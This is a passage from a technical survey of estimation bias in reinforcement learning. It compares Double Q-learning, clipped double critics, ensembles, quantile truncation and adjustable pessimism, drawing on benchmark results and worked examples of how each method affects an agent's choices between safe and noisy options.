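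In the grid world, the goal always gives a reward of 5, so there is no noise to inflate its estimated value when Q-learning takes a maximum. All the other states lead to noisy rewards, so Q-learning tends to overvalue them relative to the goal, which makes finishing look less worthwhile. If Double Q-learning underestimated values, as the lemma suggests, extra moves would have looked worse than they were, which favors finishing, the right choice in this task.

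By taking more steps, the Q-learning agent took on more risk as well as getting a lower average return. The reward for each move has a standard deviation of 11, so the rewards from four moves add up to −4 on average with a standard deviation of 22, and those from eight moves add up to −8 with a standard deviation of about 31. Van Hasselt did not measure the spread of returns, but in this task it grows with every extra step. In preliminary tests, Q-learning did even worse at higher discount factors, while Double Q-learning was almost unaffected.

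### Double DQN

DQN already has two networks. Training continually updates the online network, while the target network is a copy that stays fixed until the algorithm refreshes it, every 10,000 steps in the original version. DQN both selects and scores the next action with the target network. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed only the selection, which Double DQN does with the online network:

target = r + γ Q_target(s′, a\*), where a\* has the highest value in the online network

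The two networks are closely related, so their errors are too. Suppose all actions are equally good and the networks' errors for each action are normally distributed with equal spread and correlation ρ. The target network's error then consists of ρ times the online network's error plus an independent part that averages zero. This gives

bias of the double estimate = ρ × bias of the ordinary maximum

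With eight actions and errors with a standard deviation of 1, choosing and scoring with the same estimate gives a bias of 1.42. Using two estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 reduces the bias to 1.28, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 0.71. Immediately after each refresh of the target network, the two networks are identical, and van Hasselt and colleagues note that Double DQN then reverts to Q-learning. In a tuned version, they refreshed the target network only every 30,000 steps to reduce this problem.

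They compared the algorithms on 49 Atari games. In the table, a score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human tester. In the second test, each game began from a position a human expert had reached.

| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Tuned Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starts, 5 minutes: median | 93.5% | 114.7% | not tested |
| Usual starts, 5 minutes: mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | not tested |
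| Human starts, 30 minutes: median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts, 30 minutes: mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The untuned version used settings chosen for DQN, so its gains come from the new target, not better tuning. The tuned version also explored less and had a small change to its final layer.

Results varied widely between games. From the usual starting points, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games, lower in 18 and the same in one. In Road Runner it scored 617% to DQN's 233%, but in Centipede it scored 21% to DQN's 63%.

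Double DQN's advantage was larger when games began from points in human play, which suggests that it relied less on memorized sequences and so was less prone to the previous section's problem of agents exploiting predictable games. However, the two tests also differed in length, and neither measured whether an agent's moves were riskier than the alternatives.

### Training two separate value functions

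Double DQN trains only one value function. In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) returned to the original design with Deep Double Q-learning, which trains two value functions, each with its own target network. To update the first function, the algorithm selects an action with the first target network and scores it with the second. The functions learn from different random batches of past experience, and the agent acts on their average.

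The researchers tested one version in which the value functions share a network except for their final layers, or heads, and another in which they are separate networks. Both versions update half as often as Double DQN because each table in the original algorithm receives half the updates. The tests covered 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game and sticky actions, which add some randomness.

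| Algorithm | Typical error in its values | Games with a higher final score than Double DQN | Games with a lower one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | Largest overestimates | | |
| Two heads | Slightly smaller overestimates | 47 | 9 |
| Two networks | Usually underestimates | 35 | 21 |

Both new versions also had a higher median human-normalized score than Double DQN. Using two networks helped greatly in some games but failed in others. The average final score rose from 9,481 to 95,505 in Demon Attack but fell from 631 to 0 in Venture. All three algorithms scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

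Nagarajan and colleagues then made the two functions more independent by permanently assigning each experience to one of them. In tests on 11 games, this further reduced overestimation in the two-headed version and left its scores roughly the same, but it hurt performance in almost every game when the functions were separate networks. The researchers suggest that shared data and shared layers keep the two functions from diverging.

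When the researchers doubled the update rate of both versions to match Double DQN's, both still generally overestimated less than Double DQN, although their scores usually got worse. This suggests that the smaller overestimates weren't only due to fewer updates, which give the error less chance to accumulate. In Battle Zone, the values of the two-network version diverged downward, so underestimates can also diverge.

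The version with the least overestimation beat Double DQN in fewer games than the version with two heads did. Nagarajan and colleagues say their results do not establish that reducing overestimation caused the better scores. As in the grid world, finding a smaller average error is a poor substitute for checking which choices improved.

### Taking the lowest estimate before the maximum

Maxmin Q-learning makes the direction of the bias adjustable. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, keep N estimates of each action value, take the lowest for each action, and then use the highest of these in the target:

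target = r + γ max over a′ of [ min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′) ]

With N = 1, this is Q-learning. For M equally good actions whose errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −τ and τ, the bias is γτ(1 − 2t), where

t = [1/(1 + 1/N)] × [2/(2 + 1/N)] × … × [M/(M + 1/N)]

Here τ is the largest possible error, not a temperature. The table applies the formula to eight actions, ignoring the discount factor.

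| Number of estimates, N | Bias with errors up to 0.5 | Bias with errors up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.39 | +1.56 |
| 2 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 3 | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| 4 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.88 |

The noisier state looks better with one to three estimates and worse with four or more. The value of N that makes an agent risk-neutral depends on the number of actions, so no single value works everywhere. Dividing the same data among more estimates also makes each one noisier, and the table does not include this effect.

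Lan and colleagues tested this in a version of Sutton and Barto's task where one choice led to eight noisy bets and the other to a sure 0. The bets had a mean of −0.1 in one test and +0.1 in the other. (One passage gives ±1, but the captions and appendix give ±0.1.) When the mean was −0.1, every algorithm learned to avoid the bets, with Double Q-learning fastest, followed by Maxmin with larger N. When the mean was +0.1, Q-learning found the right policy fastest and Maxmin moved toward it, but Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy.

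This is direct evidence that a method meant to curb gambling can make an agent avoid a bet it should take. Lan and colleagues attribute the failure to underestimation. The lemma alone does not explain the failure, because the eight bets were equally good. The hot stove effect may have contributed.

A second experiment varied the reward noise in Mountain Car, a task in which an agent must drive out of a valley in as few steps as possible. The reward for each step varied randomly around an average of −1. At low variance, Q-learning, Double Q-learning, Maxmin and a method that averages past estimates performed similarly. As the variance rose, Maxmin remained much more stable than the others. At a variance of 50, Q-learning and the averaging method failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, and Double Q-learning still took more than 400 steps in some runs after many episodes.

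As in the grid world, every extra step in Mountain Car lowers the average return and adds variation. The experiment therefore shows that noise makes agents persist with unpredictable behavior that lowers their return, but the agents never had a choice between a gamble and a safe option with the same expected number of steps.

### Other ways to weaken the maximum

Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, avoid a second table by comparing the current estimates with the previous ones. They select the next action by its corrected value,

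corrected value = current estimate − β × (current estimate − previous estimate)

and score it with the current estimate. Suppose a lucky win raises the estimate of a bet from −0.1 to 0.5. With β = 2, its corrected value is 0.5 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.7, so the algorithm selects a sure 0 instead, and the win does not inflate the target. A genuine improvement also gets marked down at first, but the correction disappears as the estimates settle.

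In a simplified setting with independent estimates, Zhu and Rigotti prove that their estimator's bias lies between those of the single and double estimators, and that some value of β removes it. In practice, the right value is unknown, and successive Q-learning estimates don't satisfy the proof's assumptions. Zhu and Rigotti recommend a β of about 2 to 4, or more if rewards vary widely.

Their experiments included a grid world where each step before the end gave a reward from −12 to 10, −6 to 4, or −2 to 0. The average was −1 in every case, so only the noise changed. Across their tests, they report that their method performed better than Double Q-learning when rewards varied widely, and converged faster than Q-learning when rewards varied little or not at all. Double Q-learning learns more slowly in low-noise environments because it divides its updates between two tables.

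Waltz and Okhrin's method finds the action with the highest average value and uses a statistical test to check whether each other action is significantly worse. It then averages the values of the top action and all those that are not significantly worse.

The method gives the same average less weight when it comes from a noisier bet. Suppose a bet has averaged 0.3 over 25 tries, with a standard deviation of 1, and the alternative is a sure 0. The average has a standard error of 0.2, so the sure payment is 1.5 standard errors lower. At a 5% significance level, the cutoff is about 1.64 standard errors, so the method keeps both options and averages them, valuing the choice at 0.15. If the bet had a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference would be three standard errors, and the method would use the full 0.3.

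A significance level of 50% gives the ordinary maximum, and lower levels include more of the inferior actions. If the bet really is worth 0.3, the estimate of 0.15 is too low and the agent may avoid a good gamble. Waltz and Okhrin also propose adjusting the level during training by comparing the agent's estimates with the returns it obtains.

The method in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* phases out the maximum over actions during training, so the target eventually uses the value of the current policy's actions. Until the transition is complete, the agent can still favor actions with noisy value estimates.

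The final target can also make an agent cautious if the policy still explores. Suppose an agent walks beside a drop, where falling incurs a penalty of 100, and exploration gives it a 2.5% chance per step of stepping off. The policy's own value includes an expected loss of 2.5 for each step, even if the agent will stop exploring after training and could walk there safely.

### Errors that both estimates share

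A second estimate helps only if it does not repeat the first one's mistake. For example, if the designer adds a bonus for spread to the reward, both tables learn the inflated value and the agent keeps gambling.

Splitting the data does not add outcomes that are missing from it. If a log of ledge crossings contains no falls, the ledge looks safe in both halves. A double estimator also does not help when a return-conditioned policy imitates a lucky run, because that policy does not take a maximum over value estimates.

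Two value functions trained in the same flawed simulator can also both assign a high value to the same dangerous policy. In the learned version of Doom where monsters never fired, both would assign no extra value to dodging.

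## Pessimistic value targets and what they cost

Double estimators still overestimate values when their two estimates share errors. A pessimistic value target counters this by using a value below the average estimate, usually the lower of two critics' estimates. This steers the agent away from actions that look good only because of estimation error. But it lowers the estimate more for actions whose values are harder to learn, so the agent may also turn down gambles that a risk-neutral agent should take.

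### The lower of two critics

Fujimoto and colleagues first tried double estimators in actor-critic algorithms. A version based on Double DQN helped little, because the actor changes slowly and the current and target networks stay very similar. Training two actors and two critics, with each critic evaluating the other's actor, worked better. But the critics still shared errors, since they learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates. In some states, the second critic's estimate for the first actor's action was even higher than the first critic's, which was probably already too high.

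They settled on clipped double Q-learning, which uses whichever estimate is lower:

target = r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the actor would take in the next state, plus a little random noise. TD3 trains both critics on this same target and trains a single actor to choose actions to which the first critic assigns high values. Soft actor-critic also uses the minimum of two critics' estimates in its targets.

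The table compares four ways of calculating the target in otherwise similar algorithms. Each figure is the average return near the end of ten training runs.

| Target | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Modeled on Double DQN | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Modeled on Double Q-learning | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
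| Lower of two critics | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |

Agents trained with the lower of two critics' estimates as the target did much better than agents trained with the other targets on three of the four robots. On HalfCheetah, they scored about 8% less than agents trained with the target modeled on Double DQN, so the extra pessimism doesn't help everywhere.

Fujimoto and colleagues knew that taking the minimum could make estimates too low, but they considered this far preferable to overestimation. The actor avoids actions whose values are underestimated, so these errors spread less than overestimates do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes underestimation as usually less dangerous, although it may slow improvement. However, an underestimate can last a long time because of the hot stove effect.

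### How far below the average

The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

If the critics' estimates are 10 and 8, the lower estimate equals their average, 9, minus half the distance between them, 1. The further apart the estimates are, the further the target falls below their average.

Suppose both estimates are right on average and have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √2·σ and an average size of 2σ/√π. The lower estimate is half the difference below their mean, so on average it is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, below the true value. This bias is equal in size and opposite in direction to the maximization bias for two equally good actions.

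Real critics depart from these assumptions. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that errors averaging zero would leave no overestimation to correct, and that shared experience makes the two critics' errors dependent. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, allow for both. If each critic overestimates by ε on average and the errors have correlation ρ, their formula gives

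average error of the lower estimate = ε − 0.56σ√(1 − ρ)

The target is too low on average once σ exceeds about 1.8ε if the errors are independent, or about 5.6ε if their correlation is 0.9. Highly correlated critics therefore protect less against overestimation but also cause less underestimation.

### More than two critics

With any number of critics, the designer can set the target with a general formula:

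lower estimate = average − k × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the critics' estimates differ. For two critics, it equals half the difference between their estimates, so k = 1 gives the lower of the two. A larger k makes the target more pessimistic, and k = 0 gives the average of the estimates.

Taking the minimum over more critics also increases pessimism. With independent normal errors, the lowest of five estimates averages 1.16σ below the true value, and the lowest of ten averages 1.54σ below. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (REDQ, 2021) trains many critics but avoids such large reductions by picking a small random subset for each update. It trains all the critics toward a target based on the lowest estimate in that subset.

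REDQ updates its critics many times for each step the agent takes. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that these frequent updates extract more from each experience but increase overestimation, which REDQ reduced by using ten critics and subsets of two. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) notes that enlarging the subset of critics can turn overestimation into underestimation. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, REDQ with two critics and a subset of two is similar to clipped double Q-learning.

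Truncated quantile critics (TQC) use the spread of returns instead of the disagreement between critics. Each critic predicts a set of values that describe the distribution of returns. The algorithm pools the values from all the critics, discards a fixed number of the highest and builds the target from the rest.

Dropping the highest value estimates can penalize a gamble even when the critics model its odds exactly. Suppose a route returns 0 or 11 with equal chance, and two accurate critics each represent it with five 0s and five 11s. The pooled values average 5.5, but if the algorithm drops the two highest, the remaining 18 average 4.9. A route that always returns 5 keeps its value of 5, so the algorithm favors states that lead to it, although the gamble is worth more on average. More data cannot correct this, and the algorithm discards the highest values again each time it passes the estimate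 back to an earlier state.

*Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020), which introduced the method, describes it as controlling overestimation on the basis of aleatoric uncertainty, but acknowledges that little is known about how the two are connected. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the best number of values to drop differs between environments, and *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that designers have to tune it for each one. A number that offsets overestimation in one task could make an agent too cautious in another.

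### When caution fades and when it lasts

Disagreement between critics mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, so the caution it causes should fade as the agent learns. Suppose a safe route is worth exactly 10 and a gamble is worth 10.5 on average. Two critics estimate the gamble's value correctly on average, but with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2. The lower of the two estimates then averages 9.4, which makes the safe route look better. Once more data has cut the standard deviation to 0.2, the lower estimate averages 10.4, and the agent correctly takes the gamble.

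Noisy returns delay this change. If each critic averages its own N results of the gamble, its error has a standard deviation of s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the returns. The table shows how many results each critic needs before the lower estimate averages more than 10.

| Standard deviation of the gamble's returns | Results each critic needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 128 |
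| 20 | 510 |

All four gambles are worth 10.5, but an agent that uses the lower estimate avoids the noisier ones for longer. It may also stop trying a gamble before it has enough results to change its estimate.

If the learning rate never shrinks, the caution can be permanent. With a constant rate of 0.1, an estimate of a random payoff keeps an error of about 0.23 times the payoff's standard deviation, however long training lasts. For a bet with mean +0.1 and standard deviation 1, the lower of two such independent estimates averages −0.03. An agent using that lower estimate would usually prefer a sure payment of 0, even though a risk-neutral agent should take the bet.

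These calculations exaggerate the effect in TD3, whose critics learn from the same batches of experience. A lucky result raises both estimates, and the error they share creates no disagreement between them. If the critics' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the agent in the table would need about a tenth as many results. The shared error also weakens the correction for overestimation, because the lower estimate still includes the luck.

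Fujimoto and colleagues predicted that the minimum would favor states with low-variance value estimates and so lead to safer policy updates. Noisy rewards also make value estimates more variable, which implies that the agent will tend to avoid noisy options as well as unfamiliar ones.

Saglam and colleagues looked for the resulting underestimation by comparing TD3's value estimates on six simulated control tasks with the average return from 1,000 runs of the current policy. The critics overestimated at first and underestimated later. On Ant, the underestimate kept growing as the true values rose. Saglam and colleagues attribute this growth to increasingly varied rewards, but they used the standard tasks without changing the reward noise, so it could also have come from other changes during training, such as the higher returns.

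They also tested a less pessimistic target that takes the higher of two critics' estimates, then the lower of that value and a third critic's estimate. If the three estimates are independent and unbiased, this target averages 0.28σ below the true value, half the underestimate from taking the lower of two. The new algorithm matched or beat TD3 on all 12 tasks in their main comparison. This suggests that excessive pessimism can reduce average return, but it does not show that TD3 had been avoiding risks worth taking.

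### Correcting a belief or changing the objective

*On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* interprets pessimistic targets as a form of risk aversion. It treats the critics' estimates as a random sample of possible values and assumes that the agent has an exponential utility function. The agent then ranks options by their certainty equivalent, the guaranteed value it would consider just as good as the uncertain one. This is approximately

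average estimate + β × variance of the estimates

When β is negative, disagreement between estimates makes an option less attractive. Delétang and colleagues' formula for risk preferences has the same form, but it uses the variance of a bet's payoffs rather than the variance between estimates of one average.

TD3 and soft actor-critic match this exponential utility only loosely, because they subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, not the variance. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the standard deviation also grows tenfold, and the agent's choices stay the same. The variance grows a hundredfold, so an agent with the exponential utility would become more cautious.

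The analysis also assumes that each action has one possible next state, so its "risk" comes from uncertain estimates and not from chance events in the environment. The paper distinguishes this from conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. The table shows how the two can differ. The unfamiliar payment is always 6, but the agent has little data on it, and its critics' estimates are 8 and 4.

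| Option | True average | Lower of two critics | Average of the worst tenth of true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sure payment of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Familiar gamble on 0 or 11, equal chances | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar sure payment of 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

An agent that uses the lower estimate chooses the gamble. The gamble is the only one of the three options with a random payoff, but the critics agree about its average. An agent that correctly applies CVaR and a risk-neutral agent with accurate estimates would both choose the payment of 6.

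Pessimistic targets cannot replace an objective that penalizes bad outcomes. If a robot's critics accurately learn the average value of crossing a dangerous ledge, they stop disagreeing, so the penalty for disagreement disappears. The robot will then cross whenever the average gain is large enough, even if its designer would give up almost any gain to avoid a rare fall.

CVaR cannot replace accurate estimates either. If the critics have learned only from crossings without falls, even their worst predicted outcome is a safe crossing. CVaR can also make an agent turn down a gamble that a risk-neutral designer wants it to take, even when its estimates are perfect. A designer who wants to avoid bad outcomes needs both a risk-averse objective and reliable estimates of how often those outcomes occur.

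### Less exploration

Pessimism can leave an agent stuck with a mediocre action because it rarely tries better ones. Suppose the best action is 1, but the pessimistic value estimate has a false peak at 0. The actor moves toward 0 and varies its actions less and less, so the agent rarely tries the actions near 1 that would show the mistake. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) calls this pessimistic underexploration.

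Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic, uses a separate policy to collect data. This policy aims for an upper estimate, which adds a multiple of the critics' disagreement to their average. A limit δ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps it close to the learned policy. For a single continuous action, the algorithm moves the average action in the direction where the upper estimate rises by

√(2δ) × current standard deviation of the action

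With δ = 0.5, the shift is one standard deviation. The critics and the learned policy train with lower estimates, so the optimism affects only which experience the agent collects. During collection, the agent may still favor noisy options if noise makes the critics disagree, as with the exploration bonuses discussed earlier.

On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, Optimistic Actor-Critic reached an average return of 5,033 ± 147, about 10% higher than soft actor-critic's 4,586 ± 117 (ranges are 90% confidence intervals). On Walker2d the two performed equally well, and on HalfCheetah the results varied too much for a clear conclusion. When Ciosek and colleagues kept the shifted policy but based the shift on the lower estimate, performance fell on Humanoid and changed little or not at all elsewhere, so optimism itself mattered mainly on Humanoid, the hardest task.

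*On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* extends the idea by training two full actors, a pessimistic one for learning values and an optimistic one for exploration. Across 30 simulated tasks, the algorithm matched the best competing method's final performance with 60% of the training steps. It needs about 15% more computing time than soft actor-critic.

### Adjustable pessimism

A simpler response is to lower the average of the critics' estimates by less than half the distance between them. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues describe WD3, a 2020 algorithm whose target is a weighted mix of the lower estimate and the average. With equal weights and estimates of 10 and 8, the target is 8.5. The best weight depends on how large and how strongly correlated the critics' errors are, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

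In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues let the agent choose how pessimistic to be during training. Before each run of the task, their algorithm picks one of two settings. The pessimistic setting subtracts about 0.71 times the distance between the critics from their average, which is more than TD3 subtracts. The other setting uses the average itself, which the researchers call optimistic because the actor's influence tends to make it too high. If the return improves on the previous run, the algorithm becomes more likely to pick the same setting again.

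They added this method to TD3, along with critics that predict the whole distribution of returns. The table lists average returns over ten training runs, including those for a version of TD3 that has the same kind of critics but fixed pessimism.

| Task | Adjustable pessimism | TD3 with distributional critics | TD3 | Optimistic Actor-Critic | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,899 | 5,003 | 5,386 | 5,349 | 5,315 |
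| HalfCheetah | 13,144 | 11,170 | 9,566 | 11,723 | 10,815 |
| Hopper | 3,688 | 3,392 | 3,390 | 2,896 | 2,237 |
| Walker2d | 5,111 | 4,560 | 4,412 | 4,786 | 4,984 |
| Ant | 6,336 | 5,642 | 4,242 | 4,761 | 3,421 |

Adjusting the pessimism raised returns by 9% to 18% over the version with distributional critics alone. In the same table, Optimistic Actor-Critic scored less than 1% higher than soft actor-critic on Humanoid. Ciosek and colleagues measured their larger gain with four training updates per step, so the benefit of optimistic exploration seems to depend on the training settings.

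The fixed optimistic setting did better on HalfCheetah and the fixed pessimistic one did better on Hopper. The adjustable algorithm matched the better setting on each task. On Ant, it grew more pessimistic for about half of training and then more optimistic. Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that no fixed degree of optimism suits every task or every stage of learning.

This method suits a risk-neutral objective because it sets the amount of pessimism according to the returns the agent obtains. But it applies one setting to the whole task at a time, so it cannot correct both errors if the critics overrate one gamble and underrate another. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, by Cetin and Celiktutan, instead proposes learning the size of the penalty alongside the critics, but that penalty also depends on how uncertain the critics are.

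Kobayashi (2024), in *DROP*, builds optimism and pessimism into the learning rule itself. Let δ be the difference between the target and the current estimate. An optimistic critic replaces it with

(exp(βδ) − 1)/β

With β = 0.1, an optimistic critic counts an outcome 5 better than expected as about +6.5 and an outcome 5 worse as about −3.9. A pessimistic critic does the reverse, giving more weight to the worse outcome. If a gamble pays 0 or 10 with equal chance, the optimistic estimate settles at about 6.2 and the pessimistic one at about 3.8. These differences come from random payoffs, so more data does not remove them.

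DROP trains a group of critics with regularly spaced degrees of optimism and pessimism, then updates the actor with the median of their adjusted errors. In this example, the optimistic and pessimistic estimates are equally far from the true average of 5, so a value midway between them would be risk-neutral. With a skewed distribution, such as a small chance of a large prize, the median may not match the average. Kobayashi reports that DROP learned about as well as leading algorithms on simulated control tasks, but learning performance alone doesn't show whether it seeks or avoids risk.

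### Pessimism about fixed datasets

Pessimism matters more when an agent learns from a fixed log and cannot test the actions it overrates. *A Tutorial* (2025) distinguishes between methods that subtract a measure of uncertainty from the value estimate and methods that learn a lower bound on value. Conservative Q-learning, which belongs to the second group, adds a term to the critic's training loss that lowers value estimates, mainly for actions that are rare or missing in the log. The estimates can end up far from the true values, but the agent becomes less likely to choose an action merely because the log contains no evidence against it.

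In a more explicit approach, the agent plans for the worst plausible version of its environment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. It then maximizes expected reward under the worst of those models. If three models have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, the agent considers only the first two and ignores any danger that only the third predicts.

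The same paper describes pessimism as a way to discourage novelty, which is not always the same as discouraging danger. With the earlier log of careful drivers, pessimism would discourage the agent from overtaking on blind bends, but with a log of reckless drivers, it would discourage the agent from staying behind, which is safer.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes address both problems in *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2023). They train a policy in learned models of the environment and make it averse to both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Aversion to epistemic uncertainty keeps the agent near situations that the log covers, and aversion to aleatoric uncertainty discourages actions with unpredictable outcomes even when the log covers them well. This suits a designer who wants to avoid bad outcomes, but if the agent's objective is risk-neutral, it would refuse some gambles it should take.

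### Do well-regularized critics still need pessimism?

Newer algorithms have other ways to control value estimates. Normalization rescales the signals inside a network to keep them within a steady range, which makes extreme estimates less likely. Some algorithms also periodically reset the network's weights and retrain it on stored experience. *A Tutorial* suggests that these techniques may replace traditional ways of restraining the critic. It also asks what prevents an online algorithm from succeeding without pessimism.

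BRO ("bigger, regularized, optimistic"), which Nauman and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a large critic with strong regularization and no longer bases its target on the lower of two value estimates. It outperformed earlier methods on difficult tasks with simulated robots, which shows that an agent can learn well without this form of pessimism. But BRO changed several things at once, so its overall score doesn't show how much the new target contributed.

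Smaller critics also sometimes do better with less pessimism. Agents performed better on HalfCheetah with less pessimistic targets in both Fujimoto's and Moskovitz's experiments, and Saglam and colleagues matched or improved on TD3's performance by halving its expected underestimate.

The evidence for keeping pessimism is strongest for smaller critics without these safeguards. Removing the second critic's correction from TD3 cut its return on Ant by about 80%. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* tested a version of its algorithm in which the optimistic actor handled both exploration and value learning. Across 15 tasks, this version scored 8% as much as the full algorithm with two updates per step, and 17% with 16 updates and regular resets. Resets therefore did not make strongly optimistic targets safe, although this experiment tested a more extreme change than simply averaging the critics.

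Normalization and pessimism can also work together. In the same paper, normalizing the critic's layers further improved results on walking and running tasks while the critic kept its pessimistic target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, still teaches using the lower of two value estimates in the target as part of soft actor-critic.

These comparisons measure how well agents control simulated robots, usually in environments with little randomness. They show that some critics don't need pessimism when approximation error is the main problem. They don't show whether the same critics would choose correctly between a safe route and a noisy one. Without pessimism, an agent could return to taking the noisy route, whether or not the gamble is worthwhile.
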